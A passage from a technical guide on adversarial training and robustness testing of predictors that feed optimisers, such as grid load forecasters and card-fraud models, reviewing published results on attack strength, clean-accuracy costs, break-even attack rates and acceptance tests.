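Including four altered images in each batch gave nearly four-fifths of the largest gain against the stronger attack, without lowering clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 added less than half a point against that attack and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. The paper's other experiments used 16 altered images, each with a weight of 0.3, so together they made up about 23 per cent of the loss. With the same weight, four altered images would make up only 4 per cent.

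These results are mainly of historical interest, because the attack took a single step and the network could easily learn to resist it. In the 2019 experiment with a 2,000-step attack, training only on altered images gave nearly twice the accuracy under attack of training on an even mix of altered and clean images. Xu and colleagues also found better protection without clean examples in their larger grid experiment. A developer who faces strong attacks should try making altered examples more than half of the training data, and use the clean-data limit to decide whether this reduces performance on clean data too much.

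However, more altered examples do not always give more protection. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) studied linear predictors of wine quality and house prices. Their simulated attackers were sellers who misreported a product's features to get a higher valuation. The researchers chose how many training examples the attacker controlled, then tested the predictors on data of which attackers of varying ability had altered a tenth.

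The error was lowest when the training attacker controlled one wine or two houses. As the number grew, the error rose to about that of ordinary linear regression, which erased the benefit of the training. As with the spam filters, Benfield and colleagues conclude that giving the attacker too much influence makes the predictor overly pessimistic. Such a predictor would presumably mark down honest sellers too.

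The loss in that study gives altered and clean data equal total weight, however many examples the attacker controls. The higher error therefore came from the number of altered examples, not from a larger share of the loss. The exact optimum is uncertain, since the house-price predictor did almost as well with 13 to 23 altered houses. Still, the pattern is a good reason to include very weak training in the series and to measure every predictor instead of assuming that protection rises steadily with strength.

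### Why single-step attacks mislead

A single-step attack moves every input by the full epsilon in the direction the gradient indicates. Mądry and colleagues found that a network can learn to resist that one step and still have no resistance to PGD.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, almost all of the apparent protection from single-step training was specific to the attack used in training. The trained network classified about 74 per cent of images correctly under a single-step attack of 16 levels. When a similar attack took many steps, its accuracy was 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for a network without adversarial training.

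The same paper found a network that was more accurate under attack than without one, classifying 88.7 per cent of altered images correctly and 76.6 per cent of clean ones. The attack used the correct label to choose its direction, which left a regular pattern in the image that the network could use to identify the label. The paper calls this label leaking.

A proper worst-case attack can never lower the cost of a forecaster's decisions, because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. If the decisions cost less under attack than on clean data, the search for the worst case has failed, and the developer should discard its result.

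### How overfitting to the training attack shows

Teymourian and colleagues studied a failure called catastrophic overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR10 with single-step attacks and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It reached about 70 per cent accuracy against the single-step attack but almost zero against ten steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 84 per cent, so testing it on clean data or against the training attack would not have revealed the failure.

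Testing with attacks of other sizes exposed the problem. Under single-step attacks, the network scored 38 per cent at 3/255, 91 per cent at 5/255 and 58 per cent at 9/255. The smallest attack did the most harm, and an attacker allowed to make larger changes can always choose a smaller one. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. The network had learned to answer correctly for changes about as large as those in the training attacks, but not for smaller ones.

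The 2016 paper found that training with a fixed attack size, epsilon, protected the network only against attacks of that size, and it recommended drawing a new epsilon at random for each example. A load forecaster could have the same weakness. If every training attack shifts the temperatures by exactly 4°F, the forecaster might still fail under a 2°F shift, so the developer should test smaller attacks as well as the largest one permitted.

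Catastrophic overfitting often sets in within a single pass through the data. Teymourian and colleagues propose an early warning that compares the loss gradient at the attack's starting input with the gradient at the altered input. The two gradients point in similar directions while the loss changes smoothly. In one run, their similarity began to fall about 50 batches before the single-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no work. It may give false alarms when the loss is decision cost, because the gradient can change direction abruptly when a constraint starts to bind.

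Taking more steps in the training attack makes this failure less likely, but also makes the training stronger and slower. In the same CIFAR10 experiments, training on two-step PGD gave 83.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and 46.9 per cent under a ten-step attack. Training on ten-step PGD gave 79.4 and 50.6 per cent. If a developer trains with few steps to save time, the attacks used for selection should still take many steps.

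### Choosing an epsilon to start from

Much research on images uses an epsilon of 8/255 by convention. Teymourian and colleagues followed earlier work in using this value, except on one set of greyscale images, where they used 3/255 to keep the changes hard to see and avoid altering what the image showed. Neither number applies to a weather feed, where the limits should be physical ones taken from the threat model.

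Some data have no obvious physical limits. For these, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, choose epsilon from a target success rate, defined as

$$\eta(\varepsilon)=1-\frac{\text{accuracy under attacks of size }\varepsilon}{\text{accuracy without attacks}}.$$

They train an ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and guess an epsilon. An exact solver then finds every test example that an attack of that size could make the forest misclassify. The algorithm lowers epsilon if attacks succeed too often and raises it if they succeed too rarely. It stops when the success rate is close to 10 per cent.

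Across six datasets, the resulting epsilon ranged from 0.00015 for fraud detection to 0.06 for German credit applications, a 400-fold difference. Copying a value from one dataset to another could make the training far too strong or too weak. Gerlach and colleagues suggest running the search on a smaller forest, since using a tenth of the trees made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Once there were enough trees, their number had little effect on epsilon, but their depth mattered on the more complex datasets.

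This rule bases epsilon on how fragile the model is rather than on what an attacker can do. A more fragile forest gets a smaller epsilon, so the models that need the most protection are trained against the weakest attackers. The result also depends heavily on which forest the developer uses. When Gerlach and colleagues later trained other ordinary forests, the chosen epsilon gave success rates of about 1 per cent on census data and 87 per cent on the fraud data.

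Adapting the method may make it more useful for a predictor that feeds an optimiser. The developer can attack the predictor that had no adversarial training and find the smallest epsilon at which any decision fails the acceptance standard. If that epsilon is larger than the threat model's budget, adversarial training is probably unnecessary. If it is much smaller, even modest attacks do harm, and the series of predictors will need to include strongly trained ones. This adaptation is an inference. A gradient search can also miss harmful inputs that an exact solver would find.

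### Training above or below the expected budget

Gerlach and colleagues use their epsilon only for testing. They tune the training epsilon separately, along with the model's other settings, to get the best combination of clean and attacked accuracy. Many other studies use the same epsilon for both, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) shows why this is a reasonable place to start. Hou and Liu trained a network on CIFAR10 at each of five epsilons and attacked each version at all five. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with epsilon in units of 1/255.

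| Training budget | Clean | Attack of 1 | Attack of 2 | Attack of 4 | Attack of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

In almost every column, the network trained at the matching budget has the highest accuracy. But a developer who only needs to meet a standard can often train at a lower budget. If the standard requires 60 per cent accuracy under an attack of 4, training at 2 is enough, and it leaves clean accuracy 2.6 points higher than training at 4 does. Raising the training budget from 0 to 1 adds 51 points of accuracy against an attack of 4, while raising it from 1 to 4 adds less than 15.

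In the study of wine and house prices, training also worked best with an attacker slightly weaker than the average one in the test. Benfield and colleagues required each altered example to keep a minimum similarity to the original. The test attackers' minimums were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, averaging 0.9, while the best minimum for training was a stricter 0.95.

Training above the expected budget makes sense when the true budget is uncertain, or when the training attack searches less thoroughly than a real attacker. But the benefit can shrink quickly. Teymourian and colleagues' method takes one step of varying length from a random starting point and doesn't cut the result back to the budget, so a longer maximum step lets more training images exceed it. Raising the maximum from 1.5 to 2 times epsilon increased accuracy under attack from 45.7 to 48.7 per cent and reduced clean accuracy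 from 84.0 to 79.8 per cent. Raising it further, to 2.5 times epsilon, gained only 0.7 points under attack and lost 4 on clean images.

They also trained networks at four budgets. The table compares their method, which shortens the step when the loss changes direction sharply, with an older one that adds random noise before a step of fixed length. The attack budget appears to rise with the training budget, so lower accuracy further down the table does not mean that stronger training protects less.

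| Training budget | Adaptive step: clean | Adaptive step: attacked | Fixed step: clean | Fixed step: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9 | 66.9 | 87.4 | 66.4 |
| 8/255 | 79.9 | 48.6 | 79.1 | 48.7 |
| 12/255 | 72.2 | 37.3 | 69.4 | 37.5 |
| 16/255 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 29.2 |

With both methods, clean accuracy falls by 20 points or more between the smallest budget and the largest. Raising the budget from 12/255 to 16/255 increased the clean accuracy of MultiGrad, another method in the same comparison, from 73.5 to 74.9 per cent, but its accuracy under attack fell from 36.7 per cent to zero. An unexpected rise in clean accuracy as the training gets stronger can therefore be a sign of overfitting.

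Settings that work well on one dataset can also work poorly on another. With its usual settings, the fixed-step method reached 48.7 per cent under attack on CIFAR10, but only 18.8 per cent on the tissue images. Halving the step raised the tissue result to 37.1 per cent and lowered the CIFAR10 result to 39.8 per cent. A developer can start from published settings but still has to run the series on the system's own data.

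### One model for several attack levels

Choosing a single epsilon is difficult when the threat changes from day to day. A simple response is to draw a random epsilon for each training example. When Hou and Liu did this on CIFAR10, the network scored 87.6 per cent on clean images and 39.2 per cent under the strongest attack, 8/255. Training only at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 84.1 per cent but raised accuracy under that attack to 43.1 per cent.

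Hou and Liu go further and supply the budget $\varepsilon$ to the network as an additional input. If $F(x)$ stands for the features that the network has computed from an image, a small added network changes them to

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\,F(x)+B(\varepsilon),$$

where $\Gamma$ rescales each group of features and $B$ shifts it. Training uses random budgets, with extra weight on clean examples. The network can then respond sensitively to its input when $\varepsilon$ is low and more cautiously when it is high. The addition increases the number of parameters by 4.6 per cent.

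Given the correct budget, this network scored 93.9 per cent on clean CIFAR10 images and 45.2 per cent under an attack of 8/255. Even with the budget input fixed at 8/255, it scored 87.4 per cent on clean images, which is better than ordinary training at that budget. But on a larger collection of photographs, a bigger version of the network scored only 21.8 per cent under an attack of 8/255, while a network trained specially for that budget scored 39.6 per cent.

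A grid operator could apply the same idea to weather data by setting the level low when a second, independent service confirms the temperatures, and high when that service is unavailable. In 2020, Tang and colleagues similarly suggested switching to the adversarially trained forecaster only after a detector raises an alarm. In both cases, an attacker who stays below the alarm limit faces the more sensitive forecaster, so the low setting must still meet the acceptance standard against every attack the alarm would miss.

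## What the protection costs when nobody attacks

Adversarial training usually makes a predictor less accurate on unaltered inputs, and for most operators nearly all inputs are unaltered. The operator therefore has less accurate predictions most of the time and benefits from the training only during an attack. Whether more training is worthwhile depends on how much it worsens performance on unaltered inputs, how much harm it prevents during an attack, and how often attacks happen.

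### Why a robust forecaster gives up useful inputs

A linear forecaster shows where the clean cost comes from. Let $e=y-\hat y$ be its ordinary error and $w_i$ the weight on input $i$. If an attacker changes each input by $\delta_i$, with no change larger than $\varepsilon$, the error becomes $e-\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Its size has a simple limit:

$$\Big|e-\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|\;\le\;|e|+\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|\;\le\;|e|+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

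The attacker can always reach this limit by moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. Writing $W$ for the sum of absolute weights and squaring gives the worst-case loss:

$$\big(|e|+\varepsilon W\big)^2=e^2+2\varepsilon W|e|+\varepsilon^2W^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The other two penalise the forecaster's weights on every input, however useful that input is.

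Suppose a forecaster has temperature readings from the coast and from inland, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. On some days a sea breeze cools the coast slightly, and the small difference between the readings helps to predict demand. To use that difference, the forecaster needs large weights with opposite signs, say 400 megawatts for the inland reading and −300 for the coastal one. Its typical error is 5 megawatts. A simpler forecaster gives the inland reading a weight of 120, ignores the coast, and has a typical error of 9. With an epsilon of 0.02, an attacker can fake the breeze signal by moving the two readings in opposite directions, which adds 14 megawatts to the first forecaster's error, for a total of 19. The same attack adds only 2.4 to the simpler forecaster's error, for a total of 11.4. Adversarial training would therefore favour the simpler forecaster, although its error is nearly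 twice as large when nobody attacks.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared this kind of training with Lasso, a standard method that shrinks weights and drops weak inputs. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, the two produced almost the same weights. Ribeiro and colleagues also proved that adversarial training sets every weight to zero once epsilon reaches

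$$\max_i\frac{\big|\sum_j x_{ji}\,y_j\big|}{\sum_j|y_j|},$$

where $j$ runs over the training examples. A small example shows what happens on the way there. On three days the temperature is 0.2 below average, average, and 0.2 above average, and demand is 100 megawatts below average, average, and 100 above. A weight of 500 fits these days exactly. Training with an epsilon of 0.1 leaves the weight at 500, so the protection costs nothing, but it also changes nothing. At 0.15 the weight falls to 364, and the forecast for the hot day is 27 megawatts too low even without an attack. At 0.2 the attacker can move the reading as far as the weather does, and the forecaster ignores temperature altogether.

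In linear regression, a better training algorithm cannot remove the conflict entirely. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) calculated its size, and *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that the earlier paper also set limits on the accuracy any algorithm can reach.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

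Researchers disagree about whether more flexible models face the same conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it exists in a simple classification problem with one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose, for example, that the strong clue is either 1 or −1 and points to the right class 95 per cent of the time. Each of 400 independent weak clues averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so its sign is right about 98 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.2 can turn an average of 0.1 into −0.1, and a classifier that uses the weak clues is then wrong about 98 per cent of the time. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong clue, so it is right only 95 per cent of the time even when nobody attacks.

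Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. They searched four image collections for the most similar pairs with different labels. In CIFAR10, the closest such pair of training images differed by 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, classes in all four collections were more than two attack sizes apart. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be accurate and robust, because the attack is too small to bring an image closer to another class. Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the training methods, which produce networks that do much worse on new images than on the training images.

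A developer may be unable to find a good classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty to the amount of training data, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need far more parameters than it takes to fit the data.

The most recent theoretical result has the same limitation. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied classifiers that can draw any boundary between two classes. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, adversarial training moves the best boundary by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if that boundary is smooth, and a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. This supports Nakkiran's earlier suggestion that accuracy is lost because models are too simple. However,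 their version for finite data needs a number of examples that grows like $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With ten inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that is more than $10^{25}$ examples, ignoring constants, while a year of hourly data has only 8,760.

The argument from separate classes also fails for many forecasts, because temperature varies continuously. Suppose a large site uses 100 megawatts below 75°F and 140 above it, when its cooling switches on, and an attacker can alter the reading by 2°F. A forecaster that uses only temperature and is exact when nobody attacks can be wrong by 40 megawatts under attack. One that forecasts 120 for every reading between 73 and 77°F is never wrong by more than 20, but it is wrong by 20 in that range even when nobody attacks. An extra input that the attacker can't alter, such as a signal from the cooling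 system, would remove this trade-off. This example is an inference, but it suggests that an operator may gain more from independent data than from a better training method.

### How much newer methods recover

Recent work on images has slightly reduced the loss of accuracy. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) found that an attack moved the raw outputs of an adversarially trained network less for images on which it succeeded than for those on which it failed. They concluded that training had pushed too hard for constant outputs on difficult images. Their method lets the outputs change smoothly as the attack grows, provided the final label stays the same.

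Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that the strength of training attacks on images near a class boundary hardly affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy, so they weakened those attacks. For ResNet-18, a common image network, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 82.9 to 83.7 per cent, and accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 46.7 to 47.9 per cent. Since both figures improved, standard adversarial training must have been losing some clean accuracy without gaining robustness in return. But the same network reaches about 93 per cent without adversarial training, so the new method recovers less than a tenth of the loss.

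The 93 per cent figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, and by 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The newest network dates from 2024, though gains of a point or so since then would not change the overall result.

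Larger gains in clean accuracy tend to come with weaker protection. Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, reached 95.0 per cent on clean CIFAR10 images by training the network to treat the attacked images of each class as a separate class. They say they were not trying to match the most robust networks.

None of these methods applies directly to a load forecaster, which has no class labels to keep constant. The closest equivalent might be to let the forecast change under attack as long as the same generators stay on, so that training doesn't sacrifice accuracy to prevent harmless errors. This suggestion is an analogy and hasn't been tested.

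### Measured prices for load forecasts and card fraud

Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, measured how much protection against withheld data worsens forecasts when nobody attacks. Their network forecast a city's hourly load from six weather readings and the time. The attacker could block any of the weather readings, and the operator replaced each missing one with either zero or its average. An exact solver found the combinations of blocked readings that raised and lowered the forecast most, and the network trained on both attacks and on clean data.

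When the operator filled gaps with zeros, adversarial training raised the clean error from 5.81 to 6.83 per cent on the training data and from 6.07 to 6.95 per cent on the test data, but the error an attack could cause generally fell by more than half. Xu and Teng measured the attack error against the network's own clean forecast, not actual demand, so it leaves out the rise in clean error.

Filling gaps with averages weakened the attack and slightly reduced the error that adversarial training adds on clean data, giving a clean test error of 6.88 per cent. An operator who can fill gaps well, for example from a second weather service, may therefore need less adversarial training.

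*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) studied online card payments, of which 1.2 per cent were fraudulent. The simulated fraudster could change the amount, time or location of a payment, or switch to another stolen card. Each change had a cost based on interviews with fraud experts, and the perturbation budget limited the total cost. Melo and colleagues scored each model on how well it caught fraud while wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of legitimate payments.

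Adversarial training prevented a loss of about 30 per cent of this score under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the undefended model did no better than random guessing. On clean test data, adversarial training lowered the score by between 4 and 7 per cent, and the models trained on the strongest attacks lost the most. During tuning, the best setting had appeared to lower the clean score by only about 1 per cent. The test data came from later weeks, so developers should measure the loss on recent clean data they did not use for tuning.

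A grid operator can't tell from a percentage error alone what it will cost. The one-seventh increase in forecast error in Xu and Teng's test might cost almost nothing if decision margins are wide, or a great deal if the extra error often leaves too few generators running.

### The break-even attack rate

*E2E-AT* measured the cost of decisions directly, so its protection against attacks can be compared with the cost it adds when nobody attacks. The table gives average costs for four of the paper's forecasters, all trained to minimise decision cost.

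| Adversarial training | Clean cost | Cost under an attack of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 201.6 | 1,188.5 |
| Light (epsilon 0.02, weight 0.5) | 203.1 | 790.1 |
| Medium (epsilon 0.02, weight 1) | 219.1 | 745.0 |
| Strong (epsilon 0.03, weight 1) | 239.4 | 705.0 |

The weights are the published values of $\alpha$. As in the larger experiment, a higher value generally goes with more protection, although the paper's formula implies the opposite.

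Let $c$ be a forecaster's clean cost, $a$ its cost under attack, and $p$ the share of decisions that attacks affect. The expected cost per decision is

$$(1-p)\,c+p\,a.$$

Suppose forecaster 2 has a higher clean cost than forecaster 1 but a lower cost under attack. Setting their expected costs equal gives the attack rate above which forecaster 2 is cheaper:

$$p^*=\frac{c_2-c_1}{(c_2-c_1)+(a_1-a_2)}.$$

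The break-even point for light training compared with none is 1.5/(1.5 + 398.4), or about 0.4 per cent. Medium training beats light only above about 26 per cent, and strong training beats medium only above about 34 per cent.

An operator would face an average attack rate of 0.4 per cent, or about 33 hours a year, if there were a one-in-ten chance each year of a breach that goes unnoticed for two weeks. Bunzel compares a small loss of accuracy to an insurance premium, and the comparison fits here. In the experiment's cost units, light training adds about 13,000 a year to the clean cost and saves about 134,000 in a two-week breach. Medium training adds another 140,000 a year and saves only 15,000 more in the same breach.

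The result for light training is uncertain, because its extra clean cost of 1.5 is less than 1 per cent of the total, and retraining from a different random start could easily change it by more than that. If the true extra cost were 10, the break-even rate would be about 2.4 per cent. In the larger *E2E-AT* experiment, with a budget of 0.04, training on attacked and clean examples together raised the clean cost by 60.6 compared with no adversarial training, and the break-even rate was about 4 per cent.

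The break-even rates also depend on the size of the attack.

| Attack size | Light beats none above | Medium beats light above | Strong beats medium above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | never | never |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 26% | 34% |
| 0.03 | 0.3% | 10% | 19% |

If attacks are no larger than 0.01, light training costs less than medium or strong training both with and without an attack, so either of those would waste money no matter how often attacks happen.

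Medium and strong training also have better alternatives in the same experiment. Xu and colleagues trained one forecaster on altered line susceptance but not false weather. Its clean cost was 212.3 and its cost under the 0.02 weather attack was 726.8, both lower than with medium training. Another forecaster, trained on both threats, had costs of 228.2 and 655.7, both lower than with strong training. With these forecasters available, switching from light training becomes worthwhile at an attack rate of about 13 per cent. A developer should therefore discard any predictor that another one beats on both costs before working out break-even rates.

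The same formula gives a rough answer for card fraud. If protection lowers the score by 4 to 7 per cent when nobody attacks and raises it by 30 per cent on attacked payments, it is worthwhile once fraudsters disguise more than about 12 to 19 per cent of their frauds in this way. This threshold is much higher than the one for light training on the grid, but fraudsters have an obvious motive to disguise that many.

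Scoring a method by the average of its clean and attacked accuracy implicitly assumes that half of all inputs are attacked. Wang and colleagues rank methods this way. On CIFAR-100, their method scores 58.5 per cent on clean images and 25.7 per cent on attacked ones, for an average of 42.1. An older method, MMA, scores 60.6 and 18.4, for an average of 39.5. But MMA would classify more images correctly if fewer than about 22 per cent of them were attacked.

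Even with strong training, the cost under attack is 3.5 times the undefended forecaster's clean cost. The true figure is probably higher, because on 15 sample hours an exact solver found attacks that raised the cost more than those PGD found. An operator who cannot accept such costs needs tighter alarms, more reserve or better control of the weather data in addition to any of these forecasters.

### When the attack rate is unknown

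Few operators can estimate how often they will be attacked, but a rough range may be enough. Of the four forecasters in the first table, the one with light adversarial training is the cheapest at every attack rate from 0.4 to 26 per cent, so an operator who is confident that the rate is in that range doesn't need a more precise estimate.

The calculation assumes that attacks fall on average hours, whereas a capable attacker would wait for the most damaging ones. Xu and Teng found that the effect of an attack varied widely from hour to hour. Some forecasts could not be lowered at all, whichever readings the attacker blocked, while others changed a great deal. To allow for this, let $D$ be the average extra cost in the hours the attacker actually chooses. The expected cost is then $c+pD$, and the break-even rate becomes

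$$p^*=\frac{c_2-c_1}{D_1-D_2}.$$

If the attacker picks hours in which the extra cost is five times the average for both forecasters, the break-even rate for light training falls from 0.4 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, or about seven hours a year. But training may help least in those hours, so developers should compare the forecasters hour by hour and let the attacker choose the worst hours separately for each.

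The attack rate may also change in response to the training, so past rates are a weak guide. If protection makes attacks unprofitable, some attackers will give up, and the operator will save more than the formula predicts. If it only makes attacks less profitable, an attacker who needs a fixed amount of money or damage may attack more often.

A worst-case rule does not use the attack rate. The simplest version picks the forecaster with the lowest cost under attack, which here is the one with strong adversarial training. This rule would accept any increase in clean cost for even the smallest gain under attack, so it also needs a limit on clean cost.

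A more balanced rule compares each forecaster with the best one available at every possible attack rate, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Expected cost is linear in the attack rate, so the largest shortfall always occurs when either no decisions or all decisions are attacked. It is 483.5 with no adversarial training, 85.1 with light training, 40.0 with medium and 37.8 with strong. Strong training is narrowly the best, but only because the rule includes the case where every decision is attacked. If the operator can rule out attack rates above 5 per cent, light training is clearly the best, with a largest shortfall of 1.5.

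All of these rules use average costs, which can hide a single disastrous hour. When one wrong decision could black out a city, the operator should first limit how bad the worst hour can be, then use expected cost only to choose among the forecasters that meet that limit.

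## Testing whether the training was enough

A limit on the worst hour is useful only if the developer can check that the system stays within it. The acceptance test should run the whole pipeline, from the altered input to the cost of the final decision.

### An acceptance test for the whole pipeline

The test needs data that was not used to train the predictor or choose its settings. For each test case, the developer first runs the pipeline on the unaltered input and records the decision and its regret. An attack then searches for the inputs within the budget that lead to the highest regret. The developer repeats the search from several starting points and keeps the worst result. Xu and colleagues used three, but it is safer to keep adding starting points until the worst regret stops rising.

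The developer should report forecast error alongside the three standards for a wrong decision: the share of decisions changed, the highest regret and the number of broken constraints. The invented figures below continue the example of the operator who accepts up to €400 of regret in any hour under attacks of up to 0.04.

| Attack budget | Average forecast error | Decisions changed | Highest regret | Hours with load shedding |
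|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | – | €90 | 0 of 300 |
| 0.02 | 2.9% | 4 of 300 | €220 | 0 of 300 |
| 0.04 | 3.6% | 11 of 300 | €340 | 0 of 300 |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 16 of 300 | €2,600 | 2 of 300 |

The predictor passes at 0.04. At 0.05 the forecast error is only slightly higher, but the forecast for two of the hours falls so far that the optimiser leaves a needed generator off. An operator who is unsure of the budget should want more reserve or more training before accepting the predictor.

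*E2E-AT* reports a case where protection fades quickly once the attack exceeds the trained budget. The table gives average costs when an attacker alters the susceptance of transmission lines.

| Susceptance changes in training | Attack of 5% | Attack of 10% | Attack of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 754.6 | 2,044.3 | 3,468.4 |
| Up to 5% | 214.9 | 590.1 | 1,931.3 |
| Up to 15% | 214.0 | 221.0 | 453.2 |

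The two adversarially trained forecasters look equally good in a test at 5 per cent, but at 15 per cent one leads to costs more than four times as high as the other's.

Random changes are a poor substitute for an attack in testing. When Xu and colleagues altered susceptance at random by up to 15 per cent, the forecaster trained at 5 per cent had an average cost of 313.3, less than a sixth of its cost under a deliberate attack of the same size.

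### How many cases to test

Suppose the developer attacks 300 independent test cases and no decision changes. If the attack could change 1 per cent of decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 300 cases would be

$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx 0.049.$$

If the attack changes none of 300 test decisions, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it changes fewer than 1 per cent of decisions overall. If it changes one of the 300, that limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

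If an attack succeeds in 1 per cent of hours, it succeeds in about 88 hours a year, and an attacker who can recognise a vulnerable hour needs only one. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more tests. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove that the number of random samples needed to detect a failure grows in inverse proportion to its rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack succeeds in less than one hour a year, the developer would need about 26,000 tests without a failure, or three years of hourly data.

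Even three years of data would not be enough in practice, because the calculation assumes independent cases. Neighbouring hours share the same weather, so 300 consecutive hours are much weaker evidence than 300 hours scattered across a year. Hours from a single mild year also provide little evidence about a severe winter.

Choosing among predictors on the test data weakens the result too. If the developer tests five predictors and accepts any that passes, the chance of accepting a bad one can be as high as 25 per cent instead of 5. Using 459 cases instead of 300 brings that chance back to about 5 per cent.

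The 1 per cent limit applies only to the attack that the developer ran. A stronger attack might change decisions in many of the same 300 cases, and testing more cases would not make up for a weak attack.

### When gradients find nothing

PGD can fail completely when the optimiser solves a linear programme with predicted costs. In the earlier example, the operator needs 100 megawatts and can buy from supplier A at a predicted €40 or supplier B at a predicted €46. If both predictions are correct, an attacker who can shift each by up to €4 can make the operator buy from B, which costs an extra €600 an hour.

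PGD never finds this attack if it starts from the unaltered input, because the gradient there is zero and the search does not move. The measured regret under attack is then zero, even though a very damaging input exists. Forecasting demand instead of costs avoids the problem in some dispatch models, because output changes smoothly with the forecast. The problem returns when the optimiser chooses which generators to switch on.

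Random starting points help only if one of them crosses the boundary, which becomes unlikely as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a forecast depends equally on 24 hourly temperatures, and the attacker must shift it by half the largest possible amount to change the decision. Random changes mostly cancel out, so fewer than one random start in 50,000 would shift the forecast that much.

The methods that make decision-focused training work do not necessarily give the attack a usable gradient. One method smooths the linear programme by adding a small penalty, $\mu\|z\|^2$, to its objective. In the supplier example with $\mu=0.01$, the smoothed solution is still to buy everything from A until the gap in predicted costs falls from €6 to below €2, so the gradient at the starting point is still zero. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused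 Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, found the same problem in training, where regret stayed constant over large regions even after smoothing. Lee and colleagues also note that the gradient can remain weak.

Mandi and colleagues recommend replacing regret with a surrogate loss that has more useful gradients. A common one, called SPO+, has the gradient

$$2\big(z^*(y)-z^*(2\hat y-y)\big),$$

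where $y$ is the true cost vector and $\hat y$ the prediction. It doubles the prediction error and checks whether the decision would then be wrong. This suits training, because the gradient vanishes only when the predicted costs already lead to the right decision. But an attack often starts from exactly such a prediction. In the supplier example, the SPO+ gradient stays at zero until the attacker has shifted each prediction by €1.50, halfway to the boundary. Surrogate losses are therefore more useful for attacking cases in which the predictor already makes sizeable errors.

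A better target is the difference in predicted cost between the current decision $z^*$ and a particular alternative $v$:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal U(x)}\ \hat c(x+\delta)^\top(z^*-v).$$

In the example, this difference starts at −€600 and rises by €100 for every euro that the attacker adds to A's predicted cost or takes off B's. Once the difference is positive, the optimiser stops choosing $z^*$. The search no longer has to differentiate the optimiser, so the optimiser's flat regions don't stop it. The developer then runs the optimiser on the altered input and records the actual regret.

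For a linear programme, the developer can check whether the decision changes by running one search for each neighbouring corner of the feasible region. If no neighbour has a lower cost than the current corner, no other corner does either. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) uses this comparison with neighbouring corners for training. Using it for attacks is an inference, but it follows directly from how linear programmes work. To find the highest regret, the developer should also target more distant corners with high true costs.

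The test is even simpler for a load forecaster that outputs a single number. The developer uses PGD to push the forecast as low and as high as possible, then runs the optimiser on those two values and on a series of values between them. If any of these values leads the optimiser to a costly decision, the attack can aim for that forecast. None of these steps needs a gradient through the optimiser.

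### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

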